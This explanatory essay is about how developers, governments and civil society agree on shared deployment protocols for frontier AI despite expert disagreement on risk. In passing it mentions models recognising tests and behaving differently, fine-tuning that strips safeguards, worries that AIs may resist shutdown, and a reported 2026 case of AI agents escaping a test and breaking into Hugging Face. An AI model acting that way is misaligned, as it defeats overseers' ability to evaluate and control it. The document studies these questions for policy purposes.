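# Agreeing on deployment rules for frontier AI when experts disagree about the risks

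## What a shared deployment protocol is and who convenes to write one

A shared deployment protocol is a set of practices for testing, releasing and monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) models that several developers agree to follow. Since 2023, companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups have met repeatedly to write such protocols for the most capable models, although they disagree about which dangers matter most.

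A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Few organisations can make one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to guide, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The limit also moves, which makes rules harder to draft. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a guide for developers from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, lists GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude one category below the frontier and keeps the top category for models well beyond the state of the art. One of the guide's signs of a frontier model is that the developer lets it carry out commands in the outside world. AI agents do this, and the safety report describes them as increasingly common across industries.

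Deployment means making a model available for use, inside the developer's own company or outside it. People disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions, including Meta's, that count a model as internal only while nobody (or almost nobody) outside the company can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that test and counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks for the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not the public can use it too. If a protocol used the narrower definition, a company's duties about internal use would lapse when it began selling access, even if the same model went on writing the company's training code.

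### What a developer can still change after release

During training, a developer adjusts an enormous set of numbers called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. The four release types differ mainly in who has this file.

A developer has full control over a model it keeps internal. Its staff can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. The Partnership on AI also allows for a few outside testers in this category. Outsiders see little of the model and, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about public releases. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack internal governance for such decisions.

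A research release gives a model to other researchers so that they can study a technique or build on it. The developer keeps more control if the researchers log in to its computers, because it can close their accounts. If they receive a copy of the weights, the developer must rely on a contract and their good faith.

Most people use frontier models through a service the developer controls, such as a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Users receive the model's answers but not its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Shevlane with naming this arrangement structured access and with the reason for it, which is that the developer can enforce its rules on use, monitor what happens and revoke access. A repair also reaches every user at once. But Tse, Galeev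 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint text by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that customers allowed to fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) can override its safeguards, and that the provider can see only a little of what people do with it downstream.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Researchers can examine it directly, and a hospital or law firm can run it on its own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere. But the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what. Tse and colleagues also report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests. They rate filtering hazardous material out of the training data as among the most durable protections, because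 a user cannot restore an ability the model never learned. Filtering can still fail, since a user can supply the missing information along with the question.

Other writers divide the scale more finely. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues list seven, and Meta's framework for advanced models has five. A protocol can use any of these scales. The step that matters for it is the one from offering a model as a service to making it downloadable, because a developer can take that step at any time and can never reverse it.

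### One model from testing to withdrawal

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. It means to sell Heron as a service and may later publish the weights.

A protocol could require companies to make commitments before they see test results. In a 2023 list of nine safety processes for frontier developers, the UK government described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Committing early makes sense because a company that already has an expensive finished model has a strong incentive to find the results reassuring.

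Staff then measure Heron's dangerous abilities, and a red team (people who play the attacker) tries to get past its refusals. A protocol could prescribe these tests. It could also require external evaluation, which means testing by people the company does not employ, and set how much time and access they get. The tests cannot provide certainty. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. If Heron's weights may go public, Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own model first and strip out its safeguards, because a determined misuser will run that version.

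By now Heron's makers are probably using it to write code or grade training data for its successor. A protocol could require the company to finish the tests before this internal use begins, not just before the public launch.

Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model. A protocol could specify who decides and require written reasons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some regulatory frameworks already require companies to justify going ahead. The protocol could also require the company to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model and what limits it found.

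Staged release means widening access to a model step by step, with checks between the steps. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, as a real case. Vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework that praises this release, and the account relies on the company's own release statement. It is decent evidence that a developer can release a model in this order, but we can learn little from it about how thorough the checks were.

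Suppose that a month after launch the company notices a group of customers using Heron to look for flaws in hospital software. A protocol could require the company to watch for such patterns and to report incidents, which means telling other companies, the authorities or the public about failures and near misses. While Heron is offered only as a service, the company can close the accounts, tighten the filters or take the whole model offline the same afternoon, and a protocol could state when it must do so. A protocol could also cover major updates. If the company gives Heron a live connection to outside databases, for example, the Partnership on AI would have it go through the guidance again.

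If the company has already published the weights, its tools are much weaker. It can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can also ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove the model. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. So for an open-weight model, most of what a protocol can usefully require of the developer has to happen before publication.

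### Promises, protocols, standards, codes and laws

A rule such as "let outsiders test the model before release" can appear in nearly the same words in five kinds of text, but the consequences for a company that ignores it vary greatly depending on the kind of text.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company, or several companies making the same promise | Nobody in particular; journalists and researchers may try | Bad publicity |
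| Shared protocol | Several developers, often with civil society groups and academics | Whoever the text names, which may be nobody | Complaints from the other parties, perhaps loss of membership |
| Technical standard | Expert committees of a standards body | Auditors, if a customer or a law wants proof | A failed audit or a lost contract; legal penalties only where a law relies on the standard |
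| Code of practice | A regulator, or the experts and companies it brings together | The regulator, for companies that sign | The company has to show in some other way that it obeys the law behind the code |
| Law | A legislature | A regulator and the courts | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

The best-known voluntary commitments date from May 2024, when 16 developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks. Each framework is a developer's own policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Tse and colleagues draw on the technical standard IEC/ISO 31010, which describes ways of assessing risk and was not written with AI in mind.

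The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code that helps companies meet the legally binding requirements of the EU's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025.

A practice can also move from one row to another. Publishing a safety framework was a promise in 2024, and a California law, Senate Bill 53, now sets transparency requirements for such frameworks. So even if nobody enforces a voluntary text, legislators can use it as a draft. It can equally be used to argue that legislation is unnecessary.

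### Who convenes

A convening is multistakeholder when companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments jointly draft or agree on the rules. Consultation is weaker, because a company that invites comments on its own policy still decides alone what the policy says.

The Partnership on AI is the standard example, but it began with a narrower membership. Suleyman (2016), writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, said that the company had formed the organisation with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. On the same day, 28 September, Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported the launch as the work of five technology giants. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds Apple to the founders and says the body became multistakeholder in 2017, when six non-profit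 members joined the board. The Partnership on AI now describes itself as the joint creation of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions, but the 2016 announcements suggest that companies founded it and invited the others in later.

By the time the Partnership on AI turned to frontier models, its members included civil society groups and research centres as well as companies. *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* lists the steering committee that the Partnership formed in December 2022, which included the American Civil Liberties Union, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and several research centres. In April 2023, the Partnership announced its plan for "shared protocols" in *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*. After a dialogue that ran through the year, the Partnership on AI (2023)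 released a text for public comment on 24 October, but used the milder term "guidance".

A non-profit coalition of this sort can bring rivals and critics together, but it has no power over them. An industry body, such as the developers' Frontier Model Forum, includes only the companies that build the models, which makes technical detail easier to share. Government summits and declarations collect signatures from states and firms, and sometimes from others. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations among the first signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. A regulator has legal backing when it convenes, as with the EU code. A group of scientists sets out what the evidence supports or what research should come next, without asking anyone to make commitments. The Singapore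 Consensus, for example, is a list of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries.

There are four positions on how to make deployment rules. Some people want a broad convening, because those who bear the risks know things that developers do not and have little reason to trust a text they had no part in writing. Others would leave the drafting to the developers, who have the models, the test results and the staff who understand them. A third group wants governments to lead, because only a state can compel an unwilling company. A fourth group opposes convening at all, arguing that a text everyone can sign requires little of anyone and makes the companies look more careful than they are.

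They disagree about whether people who fear different harms can still settle on the same practices, whether companies follow the practices they agree to, and what, other than goodwill, holds a company to a voluntary agreement when it becomes expensive to keep.

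## What the experts disagree about

Public estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, or permanently deprive it of control over its future, run from zero to nearly 100%. People in the field call this number p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects some well-known guesses. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives about 50%, and the safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy give almost 100%.

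We should not read too much into these figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that people mean different things by doom. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give different numbers.

People who expect different things may disagree in several ways at once. Suppose the imaginary company asks two advisers whether to publish Heron's weights. They might disagree about how likely somebody is to use Heron to build a weapon, how bad the resulting attack would be, or whether a laboratory test is good evidence of either. Or they might agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the company should first address the risk of weapons or the unfair hiring decisions that Heron's customers are already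 making with it.

### How probable and how bad

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts about AI, along with superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall forecasts, which assume neither scenario.

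| The median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasts for 2100 differ fivefold depending on how fast AI progresses, and forecasts for 2030 differ by more. So two experts can agree on how dangerous very capable AI would be and still give different overall odds, because one expects it sooner.

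A median also hides how far apart the individual answers are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Profession does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts did not differ systematically.

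Opinions are closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some forecasters thought that events of this size would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but others doubted it.

A different study seems to give far more alarming results. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that, without new precautions, dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. That is about 70 times the institute's overall figure for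 the same year.

Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the questions. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but a purely financial loss would also have qualified. The study also used means, which a few very high answers can pull well above the median.

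The definition also shows why it is hard to agree on how bad a harm is. The Delphi study's scale put a worldwide collapse of democracy on the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Two experts who disagree about this could expect the same events and still rank the risks differently.

### Tools or agents

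Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Participants said how well they knew eight technical terms and rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read one of four short articles, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

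The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers rated the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving system 1.29 on average, and academics rated it 2.93.

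Experts in different clusters did not disagree about everything. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Some experts must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that an intelligent system will seek certain things, such as its own survival, because they help with almost any final goal. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

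This is fairly weak support for the explanation. The correlation was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The articles had no clear effect on anyone's views. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme that also funded the study.

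### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether several weeks of study and discussion would change sceptics' minds, as they should if sceptics merely lacked information. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

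The sceptics questioned AI risk experts and read background material arguing that the danger was real. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions that might bring their views closer. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasts hardly moved. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but much of this drop had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the way governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring,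 after the release of GPT-4.

Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. But the study is weak evidence about experts in general, because it had only 22 participants, the organisers chose them for their strong disagreement, and staff of the study's funder recommended some members of the concerned group. People with less settled opinions might well have changed their views more.

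The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar odds, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about timing and about whether AI would eventually kill nearly everyone. The median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

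The two groups' dates reflected different ideas of what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants were more willing to follow such reasoning. They started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents.

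The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To measure how much a crux matters, the researchers asked people how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would then be. They then calculated how far apart two people would be after each answer and averaged the two gaps, weighted by each answer's probability. For a typical pair, learning the answer to the METR question would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

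Several sceptics objected to being seen as unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another participant argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. If that is right, rule-makers do not have to agree on the probability before they act, but they would still have to decide which rules to make and which danger to deal with first.

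### Which harm comes first

Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with about 12.5% if they had picked at random. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities followed, each picked by between 21% and 24%. The experts agreed much more about who should deal with the risks, and gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

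Some experts worry most about losing control of a very capable AI that acts of its own accord. An AI can do almost any task better if it keeps running and has more resources, so it may resist being switched off even if nobody intended that. These experts think we would have to solve this problem before such a system exists, because a system that can outwit its overseers may prevent them from trying again.

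Experts who put misuse first worry that a model will help someone who already wants to do harm, which could happen whatever goals the model itself has. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They also report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in real cyberattacks. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because it comes from actual attacks, whereas the companies were responding to a possibility they could not rule out.

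Others think attention should go to discrimination, jobs and power. They point out that unfair decisions, invasions of privacy and deepfake fraud already hurt people every day. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another feared slow damage that accumulates, such as rising inequality. A member of the Delphi panel argued that concentrated power is especially hard to undo, because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it. The panel's estimates give this view some support. Assuming cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 11% for unequal incomes and unemployment, 11% for concentrated power, and 9% for AI that pursues the wrong goals. These estimates are close together, however, and all three depend on the study's broad definition of a catastrophe.

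Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this framing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI, like electricity and the internet, is an important tool that people can keep under control. Even if the technology improves quickly, they expect its effects to take decades, because companies, workers and laws adapt slowly. They would therefore rather make society resilient enough to absorb failures and recover than build policy around a sudden arrival of superintelligence. They think many defences against misuse work better outside the model. For example, a request for a persuasive email often gives no sign of what the email is for, but an email provider may be able to spot that it is part of a fraud. They also fear that keeping AI in a few trusted hands would worsen inequality and the concentration of power.

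In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with the most important technologies of a century, such as electricity, and another 35% chance that its effects would be bigger, on the scale of farming or the rise of humans. Both the comparison with electricity and the belief that it is too modest are therefore mainstream. These forecasts only partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though, because the question was about the size of AI's effects, and people could remain in control of a technology with enormous effects.

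### Disagreement inside the International AI Safety Report

Some of these opponents contributed to the same document, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists Hinton and Narayanan among its senior advisers and Kapoor among its writers. Under its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor or of the governments behind it, so they could contribute without agreeing on everything.

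The report records disagreement on several points. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the report's warning that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues describe economists as substantially divided over how much work AI will eventually displace. They also think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. These passages describe what experts in general think, so they don't show how the contributors themselves are divided.

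The report's scope partly determines which harms come first. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that uncertainty is high there, and that a United Nations scientific panel can consider the broader concerns. The 2026 edition still includes labour, human autonomy and AI-generated abuse, but discrimination is not one of its main subjects, though some experts may consider it the most urgent problem.

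### What new evidence could settle

Evidence can help most with questions about what AI will be able to do. In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on the competition's questions by early 2026. Both forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' was further off. This is a reason to take the experts more seriously on the speed of progress, but it does not show that they are right about extinction, which depends on much more than mathematical ability.

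Researchers can also test whether models resist shutdown, and economists can count jobs. Such results would change some minds, especially among sceptics who ask for real demonstrations, but they would do less to settle how far to trust arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. If a model passes a test, some people may be reassured, but others will reply that the next system will be the dangerous one, or that the model recognised the test.

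Other disagreements rest on values. No experiment can settle how many deaths would be as bad as losing a democracy, or whether a company should spend its next million dollars on people it is harming now or on reducing a small chance of harming billions. How cautious to be is also a question of values. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. More research can make both mistakes less likely, but people will still differ about which one they would rather risk.

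The surveys described here do not show how expert opinion changed after the news in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Delphi study dates from 2025, and the institute's questions on catastrophe closed on 10 June. When the institute discussed risk forecasts in September, it still used those answers for its experts. Before the incident, its panel's views had not changed dramatically. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered twice kept their estimate of AI's eventual impact within one point on a ten-point scale.

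It is unclear whether the incident should raise or lower people's estimates of the risk. A sceptic might take it as the demonstration of danger that had been missing. Someone already worried might become slightly less so if governments responded well, as happened to some of the participants in 2023. In September the institute also asked four leading AI models, whose median forecast was a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure from before the incident. This doesn't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind, because the models are different forecasters from the experts and were asked only once, after it happened.

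## The case for convening everyone

In April 2023, the Partnership on AI announced a plan for shared protocols and invited companies, civil society groups and academics to help write them. Experts disagreed about which risks were most important and how to reduce them, so the Partnership wanted "multistakeholder input from a diverse set of perspectives" before settling on practices. It did not wait for consensus because it thought companies were releasing models too fast.

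### How the 2023 dialogue began

The steering committee, which included Anthropic, Meta and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had spent the previous months looking for problems that such a group could usefully tackle together. IBM then hosted the first workshop on 11 and 12 April. *Responsible Generative AI*, Partnership on AI's post about the wider initiative, gives the workshop's title as "Protocols for Responsible Innovation of Large-scale Models". The Partnership expected dozens of people from AI labs, civil society and universities to attend. Its open questions for the initiative included what was new about these systems and how countries should coordinate.

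The Partnership started with deployment because how a company releases a model affects how far the model spreads and what happens to people who use products built on it. A company also has several chances to prevent harm before launch. Release decisions matter both to people who worry about unfair hiring and to people who worry about engineered pandemics, so both groups have a reason to attend the same meeting.

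The Partnership on AI was cautious about enforcement. It considered voluntary norms important because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects. By July, it was describing the protocols as a living document that would complement regulation, not replace it. Not knowing the effects is a good reason to make rules easy to change, but a weaker reason to make them voluntary, since a regulator can revise its rules too.

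The Partnership had already published similar guidance in 2021, on how to release AI research responsibly. According to the Partnership's *Safety Critical AI*, Meta cited these recommendations when it released its language model OPT-175B, though we can't tell from the citation whether they changed how Meta released it.

### Agreeing on practices without agreeing on reasons

Two judges may agree that a company wrongly dismissed a worker, although one cares most about fairness and the other about the incentives for employers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that people agree on what to do but not why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, he argued that people in legal disputes look for a result they can all accept and a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they disagree about an abstract principle, they move to something more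 specific.

People can also do the reverse and agree on a phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, pointed out that people who write constitutions rely on this when they use phrases like "freedom of speech" or "equality under the law". Courts then have to agree on particular doctrines and practices. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* suggest that agreements on particular outcomes also play a large part in democratic discussion.

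A deployment protocol requires agreement on specific actions, such as giving outside testers access before launch, because a principle like "test models responsibly" doesn't specify what a company should do. Some recent work starts with more abstract agreement. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two broad conditions for a good future with AI: that humans keep meaningful agency and that competing powers remain reasonably stable. They hope that people can develop concrete strategies from these conditions.

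When the Partnership on AI released its guidance in October 2023, the supporters quoted in its press release gave quite different reasons for their support. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU called the text a critical contribution but said that new regulation of documented harms was urgent. Joelle Pineau of Meta praised its treatment of open models. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI thought it could help safety practices keep pace with the technology. None of them had to give up a position to support the text. But the Partnership chose these statements for a press release, so they don't show who had declined to support the text or whether Meta would change its practices.

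Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) is a harder test of whether experts can agree, because its writers have opposed forecasts. Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and his co-authors were Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to transform the world within a few years. All six want independent auditors to test frontier systems during and after training, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They would not let current AIs control critical systems on their own. Before writing the essay, some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

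Their reasons still differ. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people can manage AI with controls that work even if its training has failed to give it the right goals. *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will break down once AIs become much more capable than people. It also says that it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AIs that have proved safe, so the agreement about critical systems may not last. The essay supports only part of the Partnership's position, because it says that developers should be *required* to disclose their safety measures.

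Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had already applied Sunstein's idea to the split in AI policy between researchers who focus on present harms and those who focus on long-term dangers. In their view, an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and people can't expect to resolve their disagreement soon. One of their examples is disinformation. Someone worried about the next election and someone worried about how society will handle far more powerful AI both have reason to protect public debate. Their other examples include military AI and norms for publishing research that people could misuse.

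They also cited three historical cases. In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. During the Cold War, scientists who opposed missile defences contributed to a 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence over policy as a result. These cases are better evidence for presenting a united position than for bringing opponents together. The scientists who opposed missile defences, for example, already agreed on what they wanted.

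Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can go wrong in several ways. If people never work out where their reasons diverge, they may not know which future question will divide them, and a change in the technology can break the agreement without warning. Signing early may also end a discussion that would have produced a better policy. And careless drafting may produce a sentence such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which anyone can sign because it requires nothing in particular. They consider this the worst outcome, because people stop arguing about principles without getting a policy. They recommend sticking to concrete requirements, such as certifying a product only after named safety tests.

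### Which practices everyone can accept

A simple formula shows which practices have a chance in a divided group. Participant i accepts practice j if

Σₖ Lᵢₖ × rⱼₖ > cⱼ

Here Lᵢₖ is the loss that participant i expects from risk k, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by how bad it would be. The term rⱼₖ is the share of that loss that practice j would remove, cⱼ is the cost of the practice, and Σₖ means the sum over all the risks. Disagreements about how likely a harm is, or how much it matters, show up in L.

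In a hypothetical group of three people, each person's expected loss totals 100 points. A attributes 90 to discrimination, 8 to biological misuse and 2 to loss of control. B attributes 20, 70 and 10 to the same risks, and C attributes 10, 20 and 70.

They discuss five practices, whose effects and costs are also invented. External testing removes 20% of every risk and costs 10, while incident reporting removes 10% of every risk and costs 4. A bias audit removes 30% of the loss from discrimination and costs 8. Biological safeguards remove half the loss from biological misuse and also cost 8. A halt rule would force a developer to stop when a model shows certain dangerous abilities. It removes 10% of the loss from biological misuse and 40% of the loss from loss of control, and costs 15. The halt rule is worth 7 + 4 = 11 to B, which is less than its cost, so B rejects it.

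| Practice | Cost | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External testing | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Everyone |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Everyone |
| Bias audit | 8 | 27 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Biological safeguards | 8 | 4 | 35 | 10 | B and C |
| Halt rule | 15 | 1.6 | 11 | 30 | C |
| Bias audit, biological safeguards and halt rule together | 31 | 32.6 | 52 | 43 | Everyone |

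External testing and incident reporting pass easily because they help with every risk, whichever one a person fears most. Support still depends on how much total loss a person expects. Someone who expects a loss of only 40 points would gain 8 from external testing and reject it, because its burden is 10. The example gives everyone the same total expected loss, which makes agreement look easier than it is when some experts think the whole danger is small.

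Two surveys suggest that practices like these exist. One of them, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would help, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before deployment would. Support for filtering a model's inputs and outputs varied more by risk, from 51% to 84%.

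These percentages are only a rough guide to r because they show how many experts expected a measure to help, not how much of the harm they thought it would remove. Loss of control, C's main worry, was not among the four risks, so the survey provides little evidence about it. The experts were also asked to assume that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them, so voluntary measures might be less effective.

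Two weeks after the IBM workshop, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They hoped the results would inform the Partnership's dialogue. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), they report that, on average, 85% agreed with each practice, and 98% wanted outside audits of models. Objections to specific restrictions were more common, with about 14% opposing a rule against unsafe open-sourcing and 16% opposing a rule against sudden jumps in capability.

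Staff at the AI companies agreed with the list more than academics or civil society did, which may be because Schuett and colleagues took some of the practices from what companies were already doing or planning. The researchers also chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the survey is poor evidence of what experts who mainly fear discrimination think. Respondents also didn't have to pay for the practices they agreed with, whereas a company that signs a protocol does.

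Dialogue can help a divided group in three ways. People may learn something that changes their estimates, they may trade concessions, or they may become more willing to accept a result they would not have chosen.

### Pooling knowledge

Developers know a good deal about r, such as how often a filter catches a dangerous request. People outside the company may know more about L. A nurse can explain that nobody on a busy ward double-checks the software, and a civil rights lawyer may recognise a form of discrimination that the company's tests don't cover. Klinova (2023), in *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, argues that developers' blind spots harm society and cost the companies money, because they miss improvements other groups could suggest. Her example is a Partnership on AI project on jobs. When it began, nobody had comprehensively mapped how AI could affect workers, so the Partnership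 drew on its mixed steering committee to fill the gap. The example comes from the Partnership's own work, so it isn't independent evidence.

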